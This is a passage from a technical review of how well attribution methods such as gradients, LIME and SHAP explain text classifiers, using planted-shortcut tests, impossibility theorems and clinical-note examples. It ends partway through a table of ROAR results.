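Bastings and colleagues used three English datasets with two labels each: single sentences from film reviews, averaging 20 tokens; full film reviews, about ten times as long; and Wikipedia comments marked as toxic or harmless. They then planted one of three rules in each dataset:

- Under the single-token rule, an invented token, "#0" or "#1", gives the label.
- Under the context rule, "#0" or "#1" gives the label only if another invented token is also present.
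- Under the order rule, both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token rules imitate a shortcut that other researchers had found in real film reviews. When a review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers learned to largely ignore the rest of the text, although "3" alone does not show whether the review is positive.

Bastings and colleagues planted each rule by copying random examples, inserting the invented tokens at random positions and setting the label to whatever the rule required, so a glowing review could become a negative example. They mixed these copies with the original data, and the copies made up about one in six examples in the combined set. For the two-token rules, they also put single invented tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the model had to learn the combination and could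 not identify planted examples just by the presence of an invented token.

They trained models on the mixed data and others of the same design on the original data, then tested both on new examples that all contained the shortcut. The models trained on mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of these correctly, while those trained on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. The other words in these examples were therefore no help in predicting the label, and the models trained on mixed data must have relied on the shortcut. Those models had also learned the original task, since average accuracy on ordinary examples fell by no more than 0.6 points.

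Ordinary words could also have contributed to the prediction when they pointed to the same label as the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on examples where the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

They graded each method by its precision, averaged over the test examples:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of planted tokens among the } k \text{ highest-scoring tokens}}{k}$$

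Here $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut, either one or two. Another measure was how far down the ranking a reader would have to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens.

### How the methods scored

The models were BERT and a bidirectional LSTM with attention, much like the network in Jain and Wallace's experiments. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. A random ranking scored 0.10 or less on the LSTM.

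| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, average of the values | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
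| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.70–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

Gradient length was the best method for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM. It found nearly every planted token in BERT, but scored about 0.5 on the LSTM's two-token rules, the same as a method that always finds one token and misses the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that carry each layer's input forward unchanged.

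Gradient times input had the opposite pattern, finding every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but doing badly on BERT. Even in the LSTM, it did worse on harder rules. On full film reviews with the context rule, its precision was 0.35, and a reader would have needed to check 212 tokens on average to find both planted ones, compared with 161 in a random ranking. Gradient times input is signed, so a token with a strongly negative score goes to the bottom of the ranking, which may have happened to one of the two planted tokens.

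Details that a highlight does not show mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the length of BERT's gradient gave a precision of 0.99 on single tokens, while averaging the same gradient's values gave 0.41. Integrated gradients with the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for text did no better on BERT than plain gradient times input, and increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made no difference. Using BERT's placeholder for a hidden word as the baseline did help. On toxic comments classified by BERT, LIME found the single planted token 67% of the time with 100 altered copies and 98% of the time with 1,000.

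Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient for checking whether a simple combination of tokens could determine BERT's output. Because length has no sign, it can't show whether a token counts for or against a prediction, which is a serious drawback in a clinical display.

Small differences in the table mean little, because every figure comes from a single training run. The experiments also left out SHAP and attention weights, and they covered only shortcuts made of particular words. A planted shortcut fully determines the label, whereas a diagnosis may depend on many partial clues, so a good score shows only that a method can pass an easy test. A bad score is more informative, because if a method often misses the one token that decides the output, there is little reason to trust it on a discharge summary classified by the same kind of model.

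### Later language models and clinical text

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural shortcut in GPT-2, an early text-generating model from 2019. They put one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones. Although the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original actor in positive reviews with the one tied to negative reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. The opposite swap in negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. These figures are averages over four training runs.

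They then checked whether each method's scores separated the planted name from a random name in the same review. LIME did this better than integrated gradients. So did a new method of theirs, which picks out the attention heads whose output clearly favours one label and scores each token by

$$s_i = \sum_{h} A_{h,i}\, d_{h,i}$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is head $h$'s attention to position $i$, and $d_{h,i}$ is how strongly the information the head would carry from that position favours one label over the other. This needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that when a model takes in a whole sentence properly, the evidence may collect at the final full stop, and the highlight would then fall there. That is the mixing problem that also affects attention weights. The comparison also ignored the sign of the scores, so it did not test whether the methods show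 which label a name favours.

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and evidence from larger models is less direct. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied errors that large language models make on common benchmarks. They estimated how much each input token contributed to the difference in score between the wrong output token and a correct alternative. The results were informative for some errors, but the method was "not universally applicable". The researchers planted no shortcut, so they had no known answer to check the estimates against.

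Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) ran the closest equivalent on clinical text in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*. They assembled 70,000 artificial documents from real sentences in MIMIC-III and labelled them with a rule based on guidelines for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A document counted as septic if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, such as a fast heart rate, without negating them. They trained LSTMs on these labels and checked how many of the words that determined each label were among the highest-scoring words.

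The classifiers were right on at least 92% of documents, but the length of the gradient recovered only 18% to 38% of the rule's words. Gradient times input did better on every classifier, reaching 50% on one. Bastings and colleagues found the same ordering for two-token rules in LSTMs.

The low percentages are harder to interpret because they could come from a bad method or a bad answer key, an ambiguity that planting a shortcut is supposed to remove. For "no signs of infection", the key includes "no", "signs" and "of", although "no" might be enough, and it leaves out punctuation that helps to show where a negation ends. The classifier with the 50% result was also less accurate than a larger one with a much lower result, and Sushil and colleagues suggest that the larger one used words outside the key. They had no check like Bastings and colleagues' pair of models to establish which words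 a classifier needed.

One of Sushil and colleagues' documents contains the phrase "negative for infection". Gradient times input marked both "negative" and "infection" as evidence for "not septic". This makes sense for the whole phrase, but would look odd to a clinician who saw "infection" coloured on its own. Sushil and colleagues therefore combined the scores of neighbouring words into rules about short phrases. On the artificial documents, these rules reproduced the classifiers' outputs with an F1 of at least 98 out of 100. On real discharge notes, they showed that a classifier relied on direct mentions of sepsis, which appeared in 70% of the septic patients' notes and 13% of the others. For a harder task that excluded discharge notes, the F1 fell to 77 even with 196 rules, too many to take in at a glance.

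### When methods disagree

Outside these experiments, readers have no planted shortcut against which to check the methods. In the film review from Bastings and colleagues mentioned earlier, the word "eastwood" ranks first by the length of the gradient, last by gradient times input and LIME, and in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with one label could not tell whether this example supports the suspicion.

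Some of this conflict may only reflect how the methods treat signs. A word that strongly lowers the output can have both a large gradient and a very negative signed score, so a method that ignores signs would rank it at the top and a method that keeps them would rank it at the bottom. But LIME and integrated gradients both produce signed scores, and they still ranked "eastwood" differently.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly looked at the top five to ten features and cared which features appeared, in what order and with what sign. One had seen two explanations that differed on whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusing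 a loan.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures of disagreement. The simplest uses the precision formula above but replaces the planted tokens with another method's top features, so it measures agreement between methods rather than correctness. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The people interviewed worked in technology and finance. Clinicians usually know less about these methods, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better.

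Researchers have tried to settle such conflicts by grading methods against substitutes for the unknown correct explanation. Atanasova and colleagues compared methods on three text tasks and three kinds of network, using five measures. They measured faithfulness with a deletion test, masking the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on. Another measure tested whether copies of a network with different random starting points gave similar explanations when they processed a text in similar ways internally. Gradient-based methods did best overall.

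That comparison is useful, but "gradient-based" covers both the best and some of the worst results for BERT in the table above. Bastings and colleagues describe a case where the choice of gradient method mattered. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, citing Atanasova and colleagues, averaged the gradient's values and found single planted tokens in film reviews only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the averaging. They also note that different substitutes for the correct answer have led researchers to recommend different methods.

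Explanation methods also often disagree on medical text. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* compared SHAP, LIME, occlusion (a form of leave-one-out that masks each token), gradient times input, and attention times gradient. For each pair of methods, the researchers measured the overlap between the two top-20 word lists by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. The average overlap was 0.27, equivalent to sharing eight or nine of the 20 words.

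Agreement was highest, at 0.33, for an abstract about a facial melanoma, where all five methods picked "metastatic". It was lowest, at 0.17, for an abstract from a catch-all category of general conditions, where no word appeared on all five lists. The model correctly classified only 6% of the abstracts in that category, and the researchers propose that disagreement between methods could be a warning that a prediction is unreliable. This idea is plausible but largely untested, because they compared the methods on only one abstract per category, all correctly classified.

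Agreement between explanation methods would not show that they are right either. In the planted tests on BERT, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision, to two decimals, on all nine combinations of dataset and rule, and both often missed the planted tokens. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Users would then see fewer conflicts, but the methods could still agree on the wrong words.

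### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens they had planted, but someone who reads a highlight usually does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. Their other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

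One study compared image classifiers that relied on a planted shortcut (a tag, stripes or blur) with classifiers that did not. A model counted as reliant if, more than 85% of the time, adding the shortcut to images from other classes changed its prediction to the class linked to that shortcut. Attribution methods usually highlighted the tag or stripes when an image contained them, but did less well with blur. On images without the shortcut, the explanations for the two kinds of model were too similar for a reader to tell reliably that one model was faulty. The methods could also highlight a shortcut that the model ignored.

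Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible shortcuts. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the faulty models. The attribution method did not help the informed group either. The only explanation that helped them measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names, and it worked only for visible shortcuts.

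*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task. But there are theoretical limits on how well attribution scores can reveal that a classifier relies on shortcuts.

These experiments used images, and an odd word may be easier to notice than a blurred background. Anyone would question a highlighted "#0" in a clinical note. A phrase from one hospital's template, such as "seen and examined", would be much harder to notice as a shortcut, because it looks like ordinary clinical language and would be highlighted only in notes that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues advise people who suspect a visible shortcut to compute attributions for the class linked to it, using inputs that contain the shortcut. A hospital could do this for a template phrase, but only if it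 already had some other reason to suspect that phrase.

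## A theorem on what SHAP and integrated gradients cannot establish

A hospital that suspects its classifier of relying on a template phrase wants to know whether the output would change if the phrase changed and the rest of the note stayed the same. Tests with planted shortcuts show how often highlights identify the right words, but only in a few chosen cases. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2022) proved that if the class of models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet, using SHAP or integrated-gradients scores to answer such questions may be no better than guessing.

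### The theorem

The result covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness, which integrated gradients and SHAP share, means that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, where $b$ is the baseline. SHAP often uses a collection of reference inputs, and $f(b)$ is then the average output over that collection. Linearity means that if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each of its scores is the sum of the corresponding scores for those two models. Both properties sound desirable and help explain why people trust these methods.

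Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a score as a kind of diagnostic test. The reader sees the scores and must decide whether the model responds to a certain feature near this input. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when the model does respond, and specificity is the probability of answering "no" when it does not. Each is a worst-case figure, taken over all the models in the class. The theorem is

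$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A person who ignores the scores and answers "yes" at random 90% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. According to the theorem, no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better combination of the two.

A model with a single numerical feature is enough to show why. Completeness then forces the score to equal $f(x) - f(b)$, which depends on the output at two points and on nothing in between. Consider three such models:

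| Model | Behaviour near $x$ | Output at $x$ | Output at $b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steeply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | Flat | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose a reader who sees a score of 0 answers "yes" with probability $q$. The reader is then right about model A with probability $q$ and right about model B with probability $1 - q$. The worst-case sensitivity is therefore at most $q$ and the worst-case specificity at most $1 - q$, so their sum cannot exceed 1. A large score is no safer, since in model C a feature that has no effect near $x$ gets a score of 0.5.

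Linearity helps extend the argument to many features. Suppose we add to any model a function of one feature that is zero near $x$ but not at the baseline $b$. The new model behaves exactly like the old one near $x$, but that feature's score changes, and a suitable function can give the score almost any value. This requires a class of models flexible enough to behave differently near $x$ and near $b$. A linear model cannot do that, because it has the same slope everywhere.

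### Wrong signs in simple models

Even in a simple model, a feature's score can have the opposite sign to the model's response near the input. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of $g(x) = x_1 - x_2^2$ for a person with $x_2 = 4$. The slope in $x_2$ there is −8, so raising $x_2$ lowers the person's prediction. If the reference values of $x_2$ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of $x_2^2$ is 13 and the Shapley value of $x_2$ is −16 + 13 = −3, which has the same sign as the slope. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12, which has the opposite sign.

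Only the reference group differs between the two cases. The value of +12 correctly shows that the person's $x_2$ raises the prediction compared with that group, but it would mislead anyone who took it as advice to increase $x_2$. For the same reason, a feature's score could change sign if a hospital computed its scores against intensive-care patients one year and all inpatients the next.

### Asking the model directly

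Plain gradients are enough to answer Bilodeau and colleagues' question if the change in the feature is small enough. The gradient measures the slope at $x$ itself, so it is large for model A and zero for B and C. More generally, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then repeatedly changing the feature and recording the model's output. They found that this can beat more complicated attribution methods. They also apply the argument to the practical tasks of detecting that a model relies on a feature it should ignore and advising someone which feature to change to get a different decision.

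For a clinical note, a query is an edited copy. A hospital could delete "seen and examined" from 500 notes, or replace it with another hospital's wording, and count how many predictions change. This tests the suspicion without any attribution scores. But somebody has to think of the question first, and the edited notes may be unlike anything in the training data, which is also a problem for deletion tests.

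### How far the result applies to text

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a flexible class of models includes some on which the scores mislead, but not how common they are or whether a particular hospital's classifier is one of them. In Bastings and colleagues' planted-shortcut tests, integrated gradients found every single-token shortcut in their LSTMs. The theorem is compatible with that success, but it rules out a guarantee that the method will also succeed on another model.

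The proof also does not directly cover text. Bilodeau and colleagues wrote it for continuous inputs and state that the result extends to discrete ones, and their experiments used tables and images. The example of models A and B does not work for a single word that is either present or absent. If the baseline is the note without the word, no input lies between $x$ and $b$, and the score is exactly the change caused by deleting the word.

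The difficulty returns as soon as there are two words. The classifier in the earlier "diabetes" example outputs 0.90 if the note contains either or both of two mentions. Compare it with an invented second classifier that adds 0.40 for each mention:

| | Either mention is enough | Each mention adds 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither mention | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Output with one mention | 0.90 | 0.50 |
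| Output with both mentions | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of each mention | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Fall in output after deleting one mention | 0 | 0.40 |

A clinician would see the same prediction and the same highlight from both classifiers. Deleting one mention changes nothing in one classifier but nearly halves the probability in the other, so a single query can tell them apart. Integrated gradients also gives 0.40 to every mention if the outputs vary smoothly between these values, as in the earlier formulas. The basic problem therefore does affect text, although the example cannot show how often it arises in trained clinical models.

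The advice about gradients applies less well to text, because a word cannot change by a very small amount. The smallest edit to a note is usually deleting or replacing one word.

This theorem does not cover leave-one-out, LIME or plain gradients, because they do not in general satisfy completeness, but these methods have other failures.

### Which models are simple enough

Later theorists have tried to identify the models for which the scores can be trusted. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, proved that SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if the class is completely free of interactions between features. They used the version of SHAP that averages over inputs sharing the known features. Their result links SHAP to generalized additive models, which have the form

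$$F(x) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

where each $f_i$ is a curve that depends on one feature.

This seems to contradict the example of models A and B, since a model with one feature cannot have interactions. The likely explanation is that Enouen and Liu treat SHAP as a function that gives scores at every input. A feature's scores across all inputs trace a curve, which would show that A rises near $x$. Someone who sees one explanation has only one point on that curve. For a word that is either present or absent, the curve has just two points, so seeing only one matters much less. Interactions such as "denies pain" are then the main obstacle.

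Enouen and Liu use their result to propose a practical check, which is to train an additive model on the same data as the original model. If the additive model easily matches the original's accuracy or predictions, SHAP can generally be trusted. They describe the gap between additive models and neural networks as extremely large for practical language and vision tasks, though their own demonstration used photographs of birds rather than text. Matching predictions is more convincing than matching accuracy, because two equally accurate models can calculate their outputs differently. If a hospital's classifier passed the check, the hospital might reasonably consider using the additive model instead.

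Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked a broader question: does an explanation reveal anything substantial about a model that its prediction had not already revealed? Suppose an observer knows only what type of model produced a prediction. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be all models of that type that give this prediction for $x$, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if

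$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

where $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the models in a set can fit random labels on $n$ points. It is not enough for the explanation to rule out a few odd models. The set that remains must be less flexible.

By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. With numerical features, the SHAP scores at $x$ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x$. A deep enough tree can isolate the other relevant points and vary its outputs there without changing the scores. If the depth has a fixed limit, the tree has too few branches to do this, and SHAP becomes informative. Günther and colleagues also found SHAP uninformative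 for additive models whose curves can be arbitrarily jagged, which is consistent with the distinction between one point and a whole curve.

Their results also qualify the advice to use gradients. Limiting how steep the model can be is not enough to make its gradients informative; the slope must also change slowly from one input to the next. They give the example of a function that is almost a straight line but has tiny, steep ripples. Its gradient at $x$ reflects the slope of the ripple, not the overall trend. The "small enough" change for which a gradient is reliable could therefore be smaller than any change a user cares about.

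Günther and colleagues consider the objection that an explanation is only meant to account for one decision and shouldn't be expected to describe the whole model. They reply that all practically relevant methods compute the explanation by probing the model on other inputs. This seems right for highlights on clinical notes, since saying that a model used the word "pain" implies something about what it would have done with a different word.

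The negative results are hard to apply to a particular hospital because they treat the model as an arbitrary member of a huge class, which a trained classifier is not, and because the researchers studied tabular data rather than text. The researchers also expect that integrated gradients may behave differently from plain gradients, because it covers a longer path through the inputs. However, their standard for an informative explanation is so low that an explanation can meet it and still tell a clinician very little, so it is a bad sign when a widely used method fails.

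They suggest that developers could disclose that a model is simple in the relevant sense, or show that its explanations remain stable across a region around the input. Without this information, they find it hard to imagine that current explanations of single predictions are suitable for high-risk uses, including under the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. They also note that the problem can be deliberate, since researchers have built classifiers whose explanations conceal what the classifiers use.

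### Repairing the scores

Another group of researchers wants to keep Shapley values but change what they average. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) reports that some classifiers have exact SHAP scores that conflict with obvious properties of the classifier. The researchers accept that the earlier examples were open to criticism, and they extend the argument to models that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change.

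*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes new rules for the value of a set of features, the quantity that the Shapley formula averages, and argues that the corrected scores are safe to use. This work is still developing, and Marques-Silva's *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a successor to SHAP called nuSHAP. If the corrected scores no longer add up to the difference in the model's output, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues may not apply to them, but someone would still have to show that they answer a clinician's question.

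Correlated features in the data create another difficulty, which a better formula would not remove. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a different theorem: when equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, no ranking of all the features can be both faithful to each model and stable across them. In clinical notes, "diabetes" and "metformin" (a diabetes drug) often appear together. One training run might produce a classifier that relies mainly on the diagnosis, and another might produce one that relies mainly on the drug. Faithful highlights would have to differ between the two classifiers, even if their predictions were nearly the same.

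Even a score that correctly identifies what the model used can mislead a reader about the patient. *Explainable AI needs formalization* explains that SHAP, LIME, gradients and integrated gradients all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model correct another variable. Suppose one reading equals a patient's blood sugar plus the machine's error, and another records only the error. A good model subtracts the second from the first, so the second gets a substantial score even though by itself it carries no information about blood sugar. The score is faithful because the model does use the second reading, but a clinician who took that reading as a sign of diabetes would be wrong.

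## LIME on kidney-stone discharge summaries, and the trouble with deletion tests

The theorem on SHAP and integrated gradients does not cover LIME, whose difficulties start with the damaged notes on which it runs the model. Miok and colleagues studied these difficulties on their 467 kidney-stone summaries from MIMIC-IV. Their length-of-stay classifier, a domain-adapted version of the transformer ModernBERT, read at most 1,024 tokens of each summary. They do not report its accuracy. This omission matters because a model trained on so few notes may have learned little, and then even a perfectly faithful highlight would mostly show noise.

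### The top few words and the rest

For each of 20 summaries, Miok and colleagues deleted the ten tokens that LIME scored highest, one at a time, in descending order of score. After each deletion, they recorded the probability of the class that the model had originally predicted. The first one or two deletions typically lowered this probability sharply, and after the third or fourth it barely moved. Deleting random tokens lowered it more gently and steadily.

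This result is fairly favourable to LIME, since the words it ranked highest did affect the model's output more than random ones. But some of this agreement is to be expected, because LIME also identifies important words by deleting words from the text.

Miok and colleagues conclude that the lower-ranked tokens explain little and that a long list of highlighted words encourages over-interpretation. Their caution is sensible, but the flat part of the curve is weak evidence for it. The researchers delete the fifth word only after removing the first four, when the probability may have little further to fall. Deleting the same word from the intact note might have had a large effect.

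### Function words, formatting marks and split terms

The most frequent of the 200 top tokens, ten from each of the 20 summaries, included underscores, numbers, "and" and "Your", as well as "no". After filtering, "blood", "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera) and "ureteral" appeared alongside "pain". Miok and colleagues think the uninformative tokens scored high because of their frequency or position in the note rather than their meaning.

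They did not test that explanation, and there are others. A count across summaries favours words that occur in every summary, whereas "cystoscopy" can only appear on the list for patients who had one. The model may also have relied on the odd tokens. MIMIC-IV replaces names and dates with underscores, and the summary of a long stay may well contain more dates. If the classifier had learned this pattern, a highlighted underscore would be faithful and would reveal a shortcut to a developer, much as "Posting" did in the newsgroup example. Filtering it out would make the highlighting more plausible but less faithful. The filter also removes "no", which can reverse the meaning of the word after it.

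Multi-word medical terms are a separate problem. LIME scores "chronic", "kidney" and "disease" individually. When a copy of the note lacks only "kidney", the remaining phrase, "chronic disease", describes the patient more vaguely but doesn't indicate that kidney disease is absent. The score for "kidney" therefore partly reflects how the model responds to the vaguer phrase.

Miok and colleagues suggest that software should find medical phrases first and score each as a unit, but they did not try this. The approach should work for "chronic kidney disease", but a dictionary of diseases would miss "admit for observation", which is one of their own examples. Whoever chooses the phrases also decides in advance which combinations of words an explanation can show.

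### Confident predictions on broken notes

For their last demonstration, Miok and colleagues invented a 37-word note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, who arrives with chest pain and breathlessness. LIME made 500 copies with random words missing. For 86 of them (17.2%), the model predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75. One of these, with a probability of 0.778, was missing "kidney", "chest" and "admit" and was no longer grammatical. Some of the confident predictions were for copies with only ten tokens.

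Their evidence isn't enough to show that this is, as they claim, a fundamental flaw in methods that work by damaging the text. They give no score for the intact note, so we can't tell whether 86 is a lot. If the intact note scored 0.95, most copies fell well below it, as one would hope. The note was also unlike the training data even before LIME altered it, since every training note came from a patient with kidney stones and the summaries ran from hundreds of tokens to over a thousand. The copy that scored 0.778 still describes a 65-year-old with diabetes, a chronic disease and pain, so a doctor who had to guess from it might also predict a long stay.

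Even when the confidence is unreasonable, the fault may lie with the model. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They tested models that answered questions about a paragraph or a picture, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Often only one or two words were left, with little or no loss of confidence.

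In one case, cutting the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did" raised the model's confidence in the correct answer from 0.78 to 0.91. On the sufficiency test, a highlight on "did" would score 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the whole question's score of 0. The model and the people who tried the same task both had the full paragraph, but the people's F1 fell from 81 (out of 100) with the full questions to 32 with the shortened ones.

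Another question was where the Broncos practised, and the paragraph named the practice grounds of two teams. Deleting "Broncos" left the model about as confident as before. Leave-one-out would therefore not highlight the one word that determines the correct answer, and Feng and colleagues argue that this would be right, since the model wasn't using the word. Similarly, the kidney-stone classifier may be predicting a long stay from scraps of text, in which case highlighting those scraps correctly shows what the model relies on, even though the model is bad.

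### What a fall in the output means

LIME and the deletion tests both run the model on notes with words missing, which are off-distribution (unlike the notes it was trained on). As with the film reviews in ERASER, the output may therefore fall because the text is damaged rather than because evidence is lost. Comparing with random deletions, as Miok and colleagues did, controls for how much text is removed but not for what kind of words. Random deletion in a long note mostly removes filler, and losing "and" may disturb the model less than losing a noun.

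Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trace the most concrete version of this objection to Hooker and colleagues, but think it needs a better argument. If a trained model's output falls when someone changes the words, the change clearly caused the fall. Asking what the model would have done if it had been trained on such inputs means asking about a different model.

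Their own argument is that readers expect a highlight to show what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the model's output depends heavily on things nobody meant to explain, such as the random numbers from which training started. In their example, a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. An attribution method then replaces a word with a placeholder the model never saw in training, and scores the word by how far the rating drops. Suppose the model rates "good" at 0.95. If one training run happens to rate the placeholder at 0.50 and another at 0.90, "good" gets a score of 0.45 or 0.05, though both runs learned the same thing about the word.

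Hase and colleagues measured the size of this effect by removing the same random tokens in five different ways and recording the model's accuracy on the damaged inputs. On film-review sentences, accuracy fell by up to 10.45 percentage points more when they replaced the tokens' BERT embeddings with zeros than when they used the placeholder BERT was originally trained with. The same words were removed each time, so the difference came only from the removal method.

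They also compared LIME with a crude method that tries random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best on the test. With the same computing budget, usually 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Random search optimises the quantity that the test measures, so its better scores don't show that it is more faithful. This problem is usually called Goodhart's Law, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates how easily one can raise removal-based scores on purpose.

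### Whether LIME gives the same answer twice

Miok and colleagues list instability among LIME's faults because LIME randomly chooses which words to delete when it makes altered copies of a note. Their evidence is indirect, since they recorded the model's predictions on copies of one note but did not report running LIME twice on the same note.

A rough calculation shows when instability matters. Suppose that the outputs on the copies have a standard deviation of 0.2, that each word is missing from half the copies, and that a word's score is the average output with the word minus the average without it. With 500 copies, the sampling error of each score is about

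$$0.2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{250} + \tfrac{1}{250}} \approx 0.018$$

A word with a true score of 0.30 will rank near the top every time, but two words with true scores of 0.03 and 0.02 will often swap places. Using 5,000 copies reduces the error to about 0.006 but takes ten times as much computation.

Published measurements are consistent with this. *S-LIME* (2021) describes running LIME 100 times on one case from a table of breast-cancer data, with 1,000 artificial data points per run, and keeping the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) reports tests of LIME on film reviews, with classifiers that included BERT. With fewer than about 4,000 altered copies of a review, slightly changing the number of copies produced significantly different explanations. The paper describes 500 copies, a number used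 in earlier studies, as small. The experiment did not repeat identical runs, and the reviews were much shorter than most discharge summaries.

Making fewer copies speeds LIME up, because running the model takes most of its time, but *BayLIME* (2020) notes that doing so makes the inconsistency worse. Software can also use the same random numbers each time so that every run gives the same highlight, but this hides the sampling error from the reader without reducing it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the explanation also varies with how close the copies are to the original, which more sampling would not fix.

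Deterministic methods can be unstable too. Feng and colleagues give an example in which leave-one-out ranked "advertisement" as the most important word in a question. After they deleted the least important word, "advertisement" became the least important remaining word.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the 10% of each input that the attribution method scores highest, trains a new model on what is left, then repeats this at 20% and so on. The new models have seen damaged inputs in training, so a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. If accuracy falls further than it does after random deletions, the attribution method has found important features.

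This test fails when a text repeats the same information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that calls a film "great" and says the reviewer "really liked" it. If a model uses only "great", a faithful highlight would mark only that word, but a model retrained without it can use "liked" instead and lose no accuracy. The problem is worse in clinical notes, which may state a diagnosis several times. The paper's version of the test, Recursive ROAR, therefore recalculates the importance scores after each round of masking, so that "liked" can be masked in a later round.

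They summarised each method's results as a percentage:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the fully masked level}}$$

A method scores 0 if it is no better than random and 100 if its first round of masking removes everything useful. They applied this measure to the diabetes and anaemia notes from the attention debate, using the same kind of LSTM and also RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

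| Method | Diabetes, LSTM | Diabetes, RoBERTa | Anaemia, LSTM | Anaemia, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 66.5 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Gradient, length of the vector | 57.4 | 57.9 | 1.0 | 18.2 |
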